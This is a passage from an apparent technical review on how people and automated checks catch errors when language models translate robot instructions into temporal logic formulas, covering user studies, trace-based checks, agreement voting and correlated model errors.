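A list of facts in braces is compact but hard to read. LtlTalk instead animates the run on its grid. *Simulation under Arbitrary Temporal Logic Constraints* (Brunel, Chemouil and colleagues, 2019) presents an interface for exploring many runs of a formally described system. Brunel and colleagues note that asking a tool for "another trace" often produces a slight variation of the last one. Their interface shows two neighbouring states side by side and lets the user pick a different next event from those that can still lead to a complete run with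 the property in question.

One example is a hotel with disposable key cards, where a former guest can get back into a room after a new guest has checked in, because the lock hasn't yet registered the new key. The user can try different events to see which other sequences lead to the same breach. This exploration doesn't need a rival formula, but the user has to decide which events to try.

A timeline can show all satisfying traces in one drawing. *What's in a Name?*, by Li, Gurushankar and colleagues, argues that sets of positive and negative examples are not enough to understand a formula. Their tool, ltl2timeline, converts the formula into an automaton, then into a regular expression (a compact description of patterns in a sequence), and finally into a picture. Each node represents one moment and shows the condition that must hold then. Some nodes can repeat any number of times, parallel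 branches show alternatives, and a grey box marks the part that repeats forever. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, by Newcomb and Ochoa, suggests using such timelines to complement explanations written by a model.

For (G a) → F d, a timeline could have two branches. In one, the alarm sounds for any number of moments, falls silent for one moment, and then anything may happen. In the other, the robot reaches the dock at some point. The first branch shows the mistake in pair A without needing a rival formula for comparison, so this check would work even if every translation contained the same mistake.

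Nested formulas produce more complicated drawings. For a single alarm, the wrong formula in pair E could be drawn as two branches. On one, the robot goes to the dock, does anything for any number of moments, then visits the charger and returns to the dock. A careful reader might realise that "anything" includes entering the kitchen. With the outer G, a new alarm can sound at any point along either branch and add obligations that the drawing must also include. Li and colleagues simplify the expressions with fixed rules because searching for the simplest equivalent would take too long, so the drawing may be more complicated than the formula requires.

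## What people notice when they read formulas, English renderings and traces

A rendering, trace or timeline helps someone catch a wrong formula only if they notice that it doesn't match the instruction. Most experiments on this question have tested how people read formulas. Fewer have used English renderings, and none of the experiments described below tested whether people can judge if a trace follows their own instructions.

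### Short formulas and common misreadings

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the work behind *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them heard a roboticist introduce LTL at a research talk. The introduction contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, though some of the audience knew LTL.

The study ran for two years in four rounds. In the first, 90 students in a logic course wrote questions for one another, and the researchers kept those that produced the most revealing mistakes. They then gave these questions to 57 students, 29 researchers who already knew LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants translated short formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether a trace satisfied a formula.

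| Wrong answers | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Does this trace satisfy this formula? | 12% | 3% | 14% |

The last row counts only answers that Greenman and colleagues linked to a particular misconception, so the true rates may be slightly higher.

The second row helps explain why people want a translator and suggests that many users could not repair a faulty formula by hand. The first row matters more for confirmation, and four misreadings account for most of its errors. The table below restates these misreadings using the household robot example. One answer could contain more than one misreading.

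| Misreading | Formula | What it requires | What people took it to require | Times seen in 427 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak until | ¬kitchen U dry | The robot stays out until the floor is dry, and the floor does dry | The floor may never dry | 34 |
| Wrong moment | G(kitchen → hall) | Whenever the robot is in the kitchen, it is also in the hall | It is in the hall one moment later | 24 |
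| Implicit always | a → F d | If the alarm sounds at the first moment, the robot gets to the dock | It gets there after every alarm | 22 |
| Exclusive until | light U reset | The light is on until a reset | The light must also go off at the reset | 21 |

Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud made the weak-until mistake, and it caught two of the researchers.

People tended to read a bare "if … then" formula as though it included the missing G ("always"), and this is the misreading most likely to let a wrong formula through. Ye and Yin's automated judge accepted a hazard-light formula with this fault, and a person who reads "if" as "whenever" would probably accept a plain "if … then" English rendering of it too. In the writing task, leaving out a G was the most common error, and at least one answer to every question had it.

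Some participants also made the mistake shown in pair E when they wrote their own formulas. One question asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on at exactly one moment. Four answers joined two clauses about the light, each sensible alone, without making both refer to the same moment. The wrong formula in pair E has the same fault in how it describes the two visits to the dock. People who make this mistake themselves may well overlook it in a translator's formula.

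All these formulas were short and were about three coloured lights or a toy-like locomotive, and participants had no software to help them. Later surveys by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, also found mistakes about finite traces, even among experts.

### Copying "until"

A person can turn ¬kitchen U dry into "the robot is out of the kitchen until the floor is dry" without knowing whether the floor has to dry. Greenman and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell from such an answer what the reader understood, and they added the trace questions partly for this reason. Of the 82 misconceptions those questions exposed, 40 were reading U as weak until, which doesn't require the floor ever to dry. The error rates for translation into English therefore probably understate how often people misunderstood the formulas.

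A template renderer copies the word in the same way, so a user would probably approve the wrong formula in pair D.

When "until" ends also causes trouble. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, contrast two readings of "x until y": one in which y becomes true, and one in which x also becomes false at that moment. Standard LTL uses the first, so x may stay true. Under Ye and Yin's definition, no flight can satisfy the drone formula. Someone with the second reading would see nothing wrong with its rendering, because they would expect "outside the band" to end exactly when "inside the band" begins.

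Another misreading came from a formula about a blinking light:

G(red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red))

One formula requires that whenever the red light is on, it is off at the next moment and on again at the one after. Several participants wrote that the light blinks for ever, but a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula. Greenman and colleagues suspect a kind of confirmation bias. They suggest that people might have avoided the error if the question had also asked for one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it.

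They did not test the suggestion, and it might not be enough. A reader who pictures a blinking light could offer a blinking trace as the satisfying one and a light that stays on as the violating one. Both would be correct, but the reader would still not have considered a light that stays off. A program that chose the traces could show that case, and the empty moment, which didn't help with pair A, would correct the misreading here.

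### Deciding what a formula permits

Someone who confirms a formula has to read it and work out whether it permits anything they don't want. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems.

Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any stationary red players. Each case combined a map with an STL specification that restricted the blue team's plans. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

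Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average. Half of the specifications in the pool guaranteed a win, so a person who always answered that a win was guaranteed would have scored about 50 per cent.

Siu and colleagues presented the specifications in three formats: STL formulas, English text that replaced each symbol with words and indented the nested parts, and decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. The length and nesting of the specifications had no significant effect either, although all the specifications were simple compared with those a working robot would need.

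Participants tended to err towards approval. They were right more often than not when a specification guaranteed a win, but wrong more often than not when it allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher than the others but were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers.

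Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the trace judgements from *Little Tricky Logic* and found signs of the same bias. People had more trouble recognising when a trace violated a formula than when it satisfied one.

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up study with 55 adults that examined whether people do better when they have to construct examples. The blue player now had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Participants saw only STL formulas and decided whether each one guaranteed a win.

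Two of the three groups had to draw paths before they could answer. Calling a formula valid required three paths that satisfied it and won, and calling it invalid required one that satisfied it and lost. For one of these groups, a program rejected any path that didn't satisfy the formula.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
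| Drawing, automatic feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing roughly doubled the time people spent but did not significantly improve their accuracy. The figures exclude eight participants who stopped making a serious attempt. Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, but guessing between two answers would give 50 per cent, so this is less of an improvement on the earlier 45 per cent than it looks.

Without feedback, 34 per cent of the paths people drew violated the formula they were supposed to satisfy. When a formula allowed a loss, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn satisfying paths than people who correctly rejected it. Many who approved it had therefore understood the formula well enough to find winning paths but missed the losing one. Some people who correctly rejected a formula did so because of a path that it actually forbids.

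Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid formulas, so the clear lean towards approval in the earlier experiment did not reappear. One participant used the promising strategy of imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. A planner isn't malicious, but it will take a forbidden shortcut if the shortcut is efficient and the formula permits it.

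### People checking machine translations

Unlike the people in these experiments, Ye and Yin's participants in September 2026 checked translations of their own requests, which they read as English renderings. They supplied 40 requirements, and each of the seven translators from the main experiment translated all of them, which gave 280 sessions. In each session, a participant took the simulated user's place and accepted or corrected each rendering.

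Participants accepted a formula in 202 sessions (72.1 per cent) and wrote 730 corrections that led to another attempt. The table compares their acceptance rates with those of the automated judge, which assessed a different, larger set of requirements.

| Translator | Accepted by participants | Accepted by automated judge | Participants' corrections per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.5% | 7.8% | 7.43 |
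| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.0% | 48.0% | 4.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 76.0% | 3.73 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% | 98.0% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 95.0% | 99.0% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 92.5% | 99.2% | 1.20 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 97.5% | 99.2% | 0.35 |

Ye and Yin report how many formulas participants accepted, but not how many of those were right. Their expert audit covers only formulas that the automated judge had accepted.

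The results for the weakest translator, the 0.5B model, show that participants were paying attention. The model made about 337 attempts in its 40 sessions, and participants accepted three. Even if all three were wrong, participants accepted errors in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts. However, many of this model's errors were easy to see. One session with the simulated user required running a laundry-room fan for 240 seconds. The rendering stated that the fan is running and the fan is running at all times, and the model repeated this formula until the session ended.

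The acceptance rate for the four strongest translators does not show how many of the accepted formulas were right. Participants accepted these translators' formulas in 154 of 160 sessions, after 102 corrections. On the main benchmark, the same models' first formulas were wrong about 14 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 22 of the 160 first formulas would have been wrong, though the participants' own requirements may have been easier. Every accepted formula could be right if participants caught all 22 errors and the translators repaired them, but if participants missed half, about 11 of the 160 sessions (7 per cent) would end with a wrong formula going to the planner.

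A careless user can inflate the acceptance rate, as the faulty judge did in Ye and Yin's simulation. Someone who approved every first rendering would produce 100 per cent acceptance with no corrections.

Other reports of people checking machine-written formulas also don't establish how many errors people notice. Ma and colleagues displayed each spacecraft requirement as a diagram of the tree their system had built. Of the 112 formulas, 13 were wrong, and all 13 were fixed within ten minutes, in one case by changing an F to an X in the diagram. This is good evidence that the diagram makes repairs quick, but it doesn't show how many of the 13 wrong formulas an engineer would have found among the 112.

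Saha and colleagues translated sections of the Virginia driving code, which average 273 words, into LTL for finite traces. Comparing a formula with such a long text is difficult, so they looked at traces that violate the formula and judged whether each one also breaks the law. The translations of 89 of the 106 laws passed. The researchers were checking their own system, and they describe passing as necessary for correctness. But a formula that is too permissive, like the wrong one in pair A, can still pass.

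*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports informally that a tool displaying example signals helped the developers find gaps between their STL formulas and what they meant. They found it useful even though they had a background in logic, but the paper gives no measurements.

### Rare errors and familiar wording

Experiments may make people more alert than they would be in daily use. Siu and colleagues' participants saw a faulty specification in about half of the cases and earned 67 cents for each correct answer. By contrast, someone who reviewed every formula from the fine-tuned translator in Wang and colleagues' tests would see about 49 correct ones for each wrong one.

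After dozens of accurate renderings, a user may start to approve them after a glance. This is habituation, a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. The user may then miss a wrong formula because they expect it to be right, like the ones before it. None of these studies measured how strong this effect is. A direct test would mix a few wrong formulas into a long series of correct ones and compare how many people catch early and late in the series.

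People may also look for their own words in a translation. Siu and colleagues cite experiments by Rick Vinter in which computer scientists who knew Z, another formal specification language, sometimes showed a matching bias. They treated a case as relevant because its words matched those of a rule, even when the rule did not apply. Hurley and colleagues left English translations out of their experiment because Vinter's work suggested that such translations encourage people to rely on everyday language habits instead of logic.

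Users are especially prone to this bias when they read a rendering, because they have just written the instruction and the rendering often uses the same words. In pair E, a user who looks for familiar phrases will find all of them in the wrong version. Adding a sentence about what the formula permits can help, because its wording is less familiar and it describes behaviour the user may object to.

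### Whether renderings and traces ask less of people

Defenders of these checks can reply that most of the poor results come from people reading formulas. Users don't need to know what the operator U means to read an English rendering, or work out what the formula permits to look at a trace. The evidence supports this reply better for traces than for renderings.

The main evidence that English renderings help is Ye and Yin's finding that people rejected nearly everything the weakest translator produced. The automated judge's high agreement with experts is also encouraging, but that result is about language models, not people. Siu and colleagues' English format is evidence against renderings, since removing the symbols did not help. That format kept the formula's structure, though, and participants had to consider every plan the formula allowed, which is harder than comparing two sentences.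 But a user who only compares two sentences can miss an error in what the whole formula allows, as in pair E.

Long formulas might be easier to understand if they were better organised. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (Luo and Liu, 2024) splits a long formula into a hierarchy of smaller ones. In its user study, people understood complex tasks more easily in this form than as a single formula. A renderer could follow the same hierarchy, but a fault in how the parts fit together would still need its own explanation.

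The support for traces comes from considering each step of the task separately. Participants in *Little Tricky Logic* made fewer errors when judging traces than when translating formulas, even though they had to work out for themselves what each formula required. In a trace check, a program works that out. Hurley and colleagues' participants struggled most to find the losing path, and a search for distinguishing traces does this for the user. Hurley and colleagues propose that software should show people such edge cases automatically. The user then only has to look at one run and say whether it is acceptable.

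That remaining step is probably easy when the run is short and the user knows what they want. Roy and Huang assume that non-experts can do it, but a program answered the questions in their experiments, as one did in the earlier test of LtlTalk. People can also overlook a detail in a list of states. In the round with 57 students, confusion about the notation for traces affected 13 of the answers, and the researchers replaced the notation with pictures.

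A tendency to say yes would also affect some trace questions more than others. In pairs A, C and E, the instruction forbids the distinguishing trace but the wrong formula allows it, so a user who approves the trace too readily confirms the error. These are the more dangerous errors, because they let a planner break the instruction without warning. The tendency does no harm in pairs B and D, where the right answer is yes.

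Siu and colleagues suggest asking people to choose among several specifications instead of approving a single one. This also works with traces. For pair C, the user could see {charger}; {dock} next to {dock}; {charger} and choose which follows the instruction "Go to the charger, then the dock", or answer "both" or "neither". The user then has to compare the order of the visits, which is where the two formulas differ.

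## Comparing repeated translations of the same instruction

An agreement check needs no user. It runs the translator several times on the same instruction and treats disagreement among the formulas as a warning sign. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample *k* translations, with enough randomness for the translator's answers to vary.
2. Put equivalent formulas into the same group.
3. Divide the size of the largest group by *k* and subtract the result from 1.

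The disagreement score is 0 if all *k* formulas are equivalent and 1 − 1/*k* if no two are. Wang and colleagues use it with five samples.

Pair E shows how it works. The instruction was "Whenever the alarm sounds, visit the charger and then the dock, staying out of the kitchen until you have done both." Suppose the translator returns these five formulas:

| Sample | Formula | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
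| 1 | G(a → (F(h ∧ F d) ∧ (¬k U d))) | No |
| 2 | G(a → (¬k U (h ∧ (¬k U d)))) | Yes |
| 3 | G(a → ((¬k U d) ∧ F(h ∧ F d))) | No |
| 4 | G(a → F(h ∧ F d)) ∧ G(a → (¬k U d)) | No |
| 5 | G(a → (¬k U (h ∧ (¬k U d)))) | Yes |

Samples 1, 3 and 4 look different but are equivalent. All three let the robot touch the dock and then cross the kitchen to the charger. The largest group contains three of the five samples, so the disagreement score is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

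A system can also use the groups to choose a formula by majority voting, which keeps a formula from the largest group. In this example, that formula is wrong, though a check that withholds formulas with scores above 0.35, like the one in the earlier worked example, would still stop it. But if the translator had made the same mistake in four of the five samples, the score would be 0.2 and the wrong formula would go to the planner.

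### Equivalent formulas with different text

Comparing formulas as text is simpler than testing whether they are equivalent, but it overstates disagreement. In the example, only samples 2 and 5 have the same text, so the score rises to 0.6. The vote then picks the right formula, but only because the translator happened to write the wrong one in three different ways.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, August 2026) measured how consistently six general-purpose models return the same formula. Each model translated each of 15 requirements from software documents five times, in separate sessions. The consistency score is the share of matching pairs among the five formulas. Two formulas match if they are identical apart from redundant brackets and the choice of letters for propositions. In the example above, one of the ten pairs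 matches by this standard, so the score is 0.1. An equivalence checker would find four matching pairs, which would give a score of 0.4.

| Model | Consistency | Correct formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.67 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super | 0.50 | 69% |
| GPT 5-mini | 0.43 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.41 | 73% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.37 | 83% |

GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model but the least consistent. In several cases it wrote equivalent formulas in different ways. If all its correct formulas for each requirement were equivalent, an equivalence checker would have given it a score of at least 0.65. Comparing the formulas as text would have raised many false alarms for this model.

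Text matching mistakes fewer equivalent formulas for different ones when translators get a fixed list of propositions and a few examples. Saha and colleagues gave four translators both. On a set of short robot instructions, all four formulas were identical in form for 84.7 per cent of instructions and had the same meaning for 86.7 per cent. For sections of the Virginia driving code, the figures were 23.1 and 25.0 per cent. In both sets, when the formulas differed in form, they usually differed in meaning too.

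An LTL equivalence checker compares two formulas by comparing their automata. Comparing every pair of 200 formulas takes 19,900 tests. A program can reduce this by comparing each new formula with just one member of each existing group of equivalent formulas, which takes fewer than 400 tests if there are two groups. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to compare two formulas φ and ψ, in which a solver searches for a trace that satisfies one but not the other, written (φ ∧ ¬ψ) ∨ (¬φ ∧ ψ).

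Programs usually rely on rewriting rules to check whether STL formulas are equivalent. If the rules miss an equivalence, one group of translations is split into two, which raises the disagreement score and can change the result of a vote. A missed equivalence also affects the method in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, which adds the scores of candidates that its rules reduce to the same formula.

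### Voting among 200 formulas

*SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses voting in a planning system for drones and robot arms. A language model first explains and paraphrases the command 20 times. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Code Llama then translates each paraphrase 10 times. The Spot toolset groups the 200 formulas by equivalence, and the system uses one from the largest group.

In one example, the command requires a visit to B in the step right after any visit to A. One paraphrase changes this to "visit A and then B", which produces the formula F(A ∧ F B). The other paraphrases preserve the meaning, and this formula loses the vote to theirs.

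| Test set | Correct without voting | Correct with voting |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor navigation (OSM) | 92.7% | 96.6% |
| Simulated rooms (CleanUp World) | 91.0% | 96.0% |
| Drone navigation | 88.4% | 98.0% |
| Tabletop manipulation | 87.4% | 95.2% |

Voting removed more than half of the errors in every test set. The drone formulas were large, with automata averaging 354 states and more than 21,000 transitions. But Wu and colleagues generated the drone and tabletop formulas with the same kind of grammar as the training data, and report no test on structures withheld from training. The results are therefore better evidence about familiar structures than about new ones.

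The argument for voting is that if a model is right more than 50 per cent of the time, a majority vote over repeated translations can give high confidence in the result. This is true if errors are independent. If each translation has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority of five is right 68 per cent of the time, and a majority of 200 more than 99 per cent of the time.

However, the translator must be right more than half the time on the instruction at hand, not just on average across instructions. Suppose a translator always gets the same 60 instructions out of 100 right and, for each of the other 40, gives the same wrong formula every time. Its average accuracy is 60 per cent, and voting does not improve it. Every disagreement score is 0, including those for the 40 wrong formulas.

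The SELP results show signs of such repeated mistakes. If each sample for the drone commands had an independent 88.4 per cent chance of being right, a vote among 200 samples would almost never fail. The actual vote failed on 2 per cent of the drone commands and 4.8 per cent of the tabletop ones. In most of these failures, the translator probably produced one wrong formula more often than the right one, or the reference formula was based on a different reading of the command.

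### Three sources of variation

Repeated translations can differ because of chance, because the instruction is reworded, or because different models produce them. In all three cases, some errors remain correlated across translations.

| Source of variation | What changes | Errors the translations can still share |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling one model | Random choices while writing the formula | Misreadings that come from the model, its prompt or the wording |
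| Paraphrasing the instruction | The wording | The model's misunderstanding of an operator, or a mistake by the paraphraser |
| Using several models | Weights and some of the training data | Common conventions, ambiguity in the instruction, misleading examples in a shared prompt |

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a single model repeats. They asked language models trivia and science questions and called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples and the model's most likely answer all had the same wrong meaning. Larger models made far fewer other errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. A detector based on disagreement had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. The low scores follow largely from the definition, since self-consistent errors produce almost no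 disagreement.

Paraphrasing an instruction helps if its wording caused the mistake. In *LTLGUARD*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) tested this on a few requirements with Qwen2.5, a model with 14 billion parameters. Without their additional tools, the model translated both "Every message is eventually delivered" and "Every message will sooner or later be delivered" as G F delivered. This formula requires deliveries to keep happening forever, even if nobody sends a message. A third paraphrase produced a different wrong formula, so a majority vote among the three would have chosen G F delivered.

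Examples in the prompt can also cause shared mistakes. When Andresel and colleagues changed the formula attached to one stored example, the translation of a similar requirement changed in the same way. If an example's formula is wrong, every sample that uses the example can repeat the mistake, even if the samples come from different models.

Evidence is mixed on whether different models make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. Models from the same company shared errors more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. But Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only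 9.6 per cent of the self-consistent errors of a Qwen2.5 model. Their questions were open-ended, which leaves more ways to be wrong, and they counted only errors that both models made consistently.

A formula can also be wrong in many ways, but a few mistakes are much more likely than the rest. One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements allows a manual override except under two conditions. Six models each translated it five times. Only 5 of the 30 formulas were right, and four of the models were wrong every time. Many of the formulas permitted the override when neither condition held but did not forbid it when either one did. The models came from four companies, so even a panel of models from different companies could have agreed on this mistake.

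*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gives a way to measure such overlap. The method pairs every run of one model with every run of another, leaves out pairs in which both are right, and calculates the share of the remaining pairs in which both give the same wrong answer. Suppose one model produces the wrong formula in pair E in three of five runs, and another produces it in four of five. Of the 25 pairs of runs, both models are right in 2 and both are wrong in 12, so the overlap is 12 out of 23, or 52 per cent.

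### Using disagreements to correct formulas

Voting counts the formulas in each group but ignores how the groups differ. NeuroSTAR, which Saha and colleagues presented in September 2026, uses the differences to improve the formulas. It works on finite traces and proceeds in rounds:

1. Four translators each write a formula. They are Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each with a low and a high setting for randomness, and all four see the same examples.
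2. For each candidate, the program builds two automata. One accepts the traces that only this candidate accepts, and the other accepts the traces that this candidate rejects but at least one other candidate accepts.
3. In the benchmark tests, the program picks up to five traces from each automaton, each at most five moments long. It chooses traces that together cover as many of the automaton's transitions as possible.
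4. Kimi K2.5 acts as a judge and decides whether the instruction allows each trace.
5. Each translator receives the verdicts on its own candidate, the reasons for them and an anonymous list of all the candidates. It then writes a new formula.

The rounds stop when all candidates are equivalent, or when at least three candidates need few corrections and the one most similar to the others is close enough to another of them.

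Suppose three translators solve pair E correctly and the fourth writes the wrong formula. Only the fourth formula accepts the trace {alarm}; {dock}; {kitchen}; {charger}; {dock}. A competent judge rejects this trace, and the fourth translator is told that its formula must exclude it.

If three translators write equivalent formulas that are too permissive and one writes the right formula, the judge has no trace with which to correct the majority. No wrong candidate accepts a trace that all the others reject, and each accepts every trace that the right formula accepts, so both automata for each wrong candidate are empty. The judge sees the forbidden shortcut only as a possible addition to the right formula, and rejecting it leaves the wrong candidates unchanged. If a candidate with no traces to judge counts as needing no corrections, the rounds stop and NeuroSTAR returns the wrong formula.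 If the wrong formulas are too strict instead, the judge can object because the right formula accepts traces that they reject.

Saha and colleagues tested NeuroSTAR on four datasets, after removing faulty reference formulas and other unsuitable pairs. They also removed 76 of the 100 test pairs in LangNL, which comes from Lang2LTL, because those pairs also appeared among the training examples. They made stricter versions of two datasets by leaving out instructions with ambiguous timing. For example, an instruction to go "first" to one place and then to another leaves unclear whether the robot may visit the second place before the first.

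NeuroSTAR was compared with three other methods. AdaRule's prompt includes translation rules learned from training pairs, and LfF's includes similar stored examples. Few-shot prompting uses the same four translators and examples as NeuroSTAR, but it scores each translator's first formula and averages the four scores.

| Test set | AdaRule | LfF | Few-shot prompting | NeuroSTAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
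| ConfoNL (robot instructions) | 77.6% | 68.4% | 86.2% | 87.8% |
| SynthNL (eight generated patterns) | 78.9% | 43.2% | 76.5% | 75.8% |
| SpecNL (from nl2spec) | 92.9% | 85.7% | 87.5% | 92.9% |
| LangNL (from Lang2LTL) | 94.1% | 76.5% | 89.7% | 94.1% |
| ConfoNL, strict | 88.1% | 75.0% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| SynthNL, strict | 81.6% | 75.5% | 97.4% | 100.0% |

On the strict datasets, NeuroSTAR beat AdaRule, the best earlier method, by 8 and 18 percentage points. Few-shot prompting already did well, so most of this advantage comes from the models and the prompt. NeuroSTAR's average gain over few-shot prompting is less than 3 points, and it did slightly worse on the first version of SynthNL. LangNL had at most 24 test pairs after cleaning, so the gain there amounts to about one formula. Saha and colleagues do not report a plain vote among the four translators, so the table does not show how much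 the traces add beyond pooling the answers.

On ConfoNL, the translators' first formulas already agreed for 86.7 per cent of instructions, which left few instructions for NeuroSTAR to work on. Some of the agreed formulas must have differed from the reference, since the average translator matched it for only 86.2 per cent of instructions.

The first candidates agreed far less often for the driving code, matching for only a quarter of the sections, but 107 of 108 sections reached a final formula within eight rounds. The human review described earlier failed 17 of the 106 formulas it covered. One final formula forbids a single proposition called "aggressive driving", because the available propositions didn't cover most of the behaviours that the law describes. Four translators can easily agree on such a formula even though it leaves out the law's details.

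### Impossible, trivial and conflicting formulas

Tests of internal consistency, unlike an agreement check, need only one translation of each instruction. A satisfiability test checks whether any trace satisfies the formula. A triviality test checks whether every trace does, in which case the formula requires nothing. A conflict test checks whether one trace can satisfy several requirements at once.

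These tests catch some serious mistakes, such as the drone formula that no flight can satisfy. One of the 107 final formulas for the driving code was trivially true.

LTLGuard, the system by Andresel and colleagues, adds a conflict test to translation by small models. If the requirements conflict, a solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a subset of them that is already impossible to satisfy together. The researchers tried it on three requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. Correct translations conflict:

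G(request → F granted) ∧ G ¬granted ∧ F request

Rewording the second requirement as "no request shall be granted" led the model to write G ¬request, which forbids requests instead of grants. The formulas still conflicted, but the core now consisted of G ¬request and F request, which exposed the mistranslation. Without the third requirement, the test would have found no conflict, because a trace with no requests satisfies the other two formulas. With other wordings, one version of LTLGuard translated each requirement correctly but joined them with "or" instead of "and". This hid the real conflict, because a trace then had to satisfy only one requirement.

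All the wrong formulas in pairs A to E pass the satisfiability and triviality tests. Moving a bracket or changing an operator usually turns one reasonable requirement into another that is also satisfiable. A conflict test can catch two of the five wrong formulas if the system has the right additional fact.

| Pair | Wrong formula | Fact that conflicts with it but not with the right formula |
|---|---|---|
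| A: scope | (G a) → F d | None |
| B: connective | G(a ∧ F d) | The alarm is silent at some moment: F ¬a |
| C: order | F h ∧ F d | None |
| D: until | ¬k U y | The floor never dries: G ¬y |
| E: composition | G(a → (F(h ∧ F d) ∧ (¬k U d))) | None |

No additional fact can help with A, C or E. Their wrong formulas are too permissive, so anything that conflicts with the wrong formula conflicts with the right one too. The wrong formula can even hide a real conflict. For example, if the alarm will sound at some point and another rule bans the robot from the dock, the right formula in pair A conflicts with these two facts, but the wrong one doesn't.

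### When every translation has the same mistake

The main objection to agreement checks has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agreement distinguishes right formulas from wrong ones only if wrong formulas vary between samples.
2. Samples share an instruction, and often a model and a prompt, so a mistake that comes from any of these can recur in all of them.
3. On a novel composition, a translator tends to fall back on a familiar arrangement, which leads it to the same wrong formula each time.
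4. Agreement on a novel composition is therefore weak evidence that the formula is right.

The disagreement score can reveal an error only if the samples vary. A wrong formula repeated in every sample scores 0, just as a consistently correct one does. This happened in Wang and colleagues' measurements, where 77.8 per cent of their STL translations with inconsistent samples were wrong, but so were 37.5 per cent of those with consistent samples.

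Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often a model's wrong answers coincide. For a problem with *n* wrong samples, of which *n*ₐ give the particular wrong answer *a*, the collision index is

C = Σₐ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

C is the chance that two wrong samples, picked at random, are equivalent. In the five samples for pair E, all three wrong formulas are equivalent, so C = 1. If only two of the three were equivalent, C would be 1/3.

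Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with and without written reasoning, keeping each model's weights the same, and took eight samples per problem. With reasoning turned on, the collision index rose in all ten comparisons on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. For the larger model on one mathematics benchmark, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell with reasoning, from 37 to 14 per cent on average. If the same holds for translators, a reasoning model would send fewer wrong formulas to the planner, but an agreement check would catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

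The claim about novel compositions has less direct support. Lang2LTL wrote simple sequences of goals when unfamiliar requirements called for nested conditions, which fits the idea that translators fall back on familiar structures. In Wang and colleagues' simplest set of LTL instructions, where nearly all errors were structural, the disagreement score had an AUROC of 0.556, barely better than chance. But these instructions were short, and the experiment did not test whether their structures were new to the model.

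Other evidence suggests that complexity can increase disagreement. The AUROC rose to 0.646 for LTL instructions with more propositions, and translators disagreed about most sections of the driving code. A translator may make varied mistakes on a long, unfamiliar instruction, which lets the check flag them. Pair E is riskier because one wrong formula is especially likely, and a translator that can handle both of the pair's clauses could easily produce that formula every time.

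Saha and colleagues acknowledge that all their translators can write the same wrong formula. NeuroSTAR still stops when the translators agree, because in the team's tests they were much more likely to agree on a correct formula than on a wrong one. That result may not hold for novel compositions, which translators get right less often.

None of these experiments measured how often wrong formulas match each other on novel compositions. To find out, researchers could withhold whole templates from training, as Liu and colleagues did, then sample each unfamiliar instruction several times and calculate the collision index for the wrong formulas. If the index were close to 1, an agreement check would miss most instructions that the translator consistently gets wrong.

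## Withholding a formula when its score is too poor

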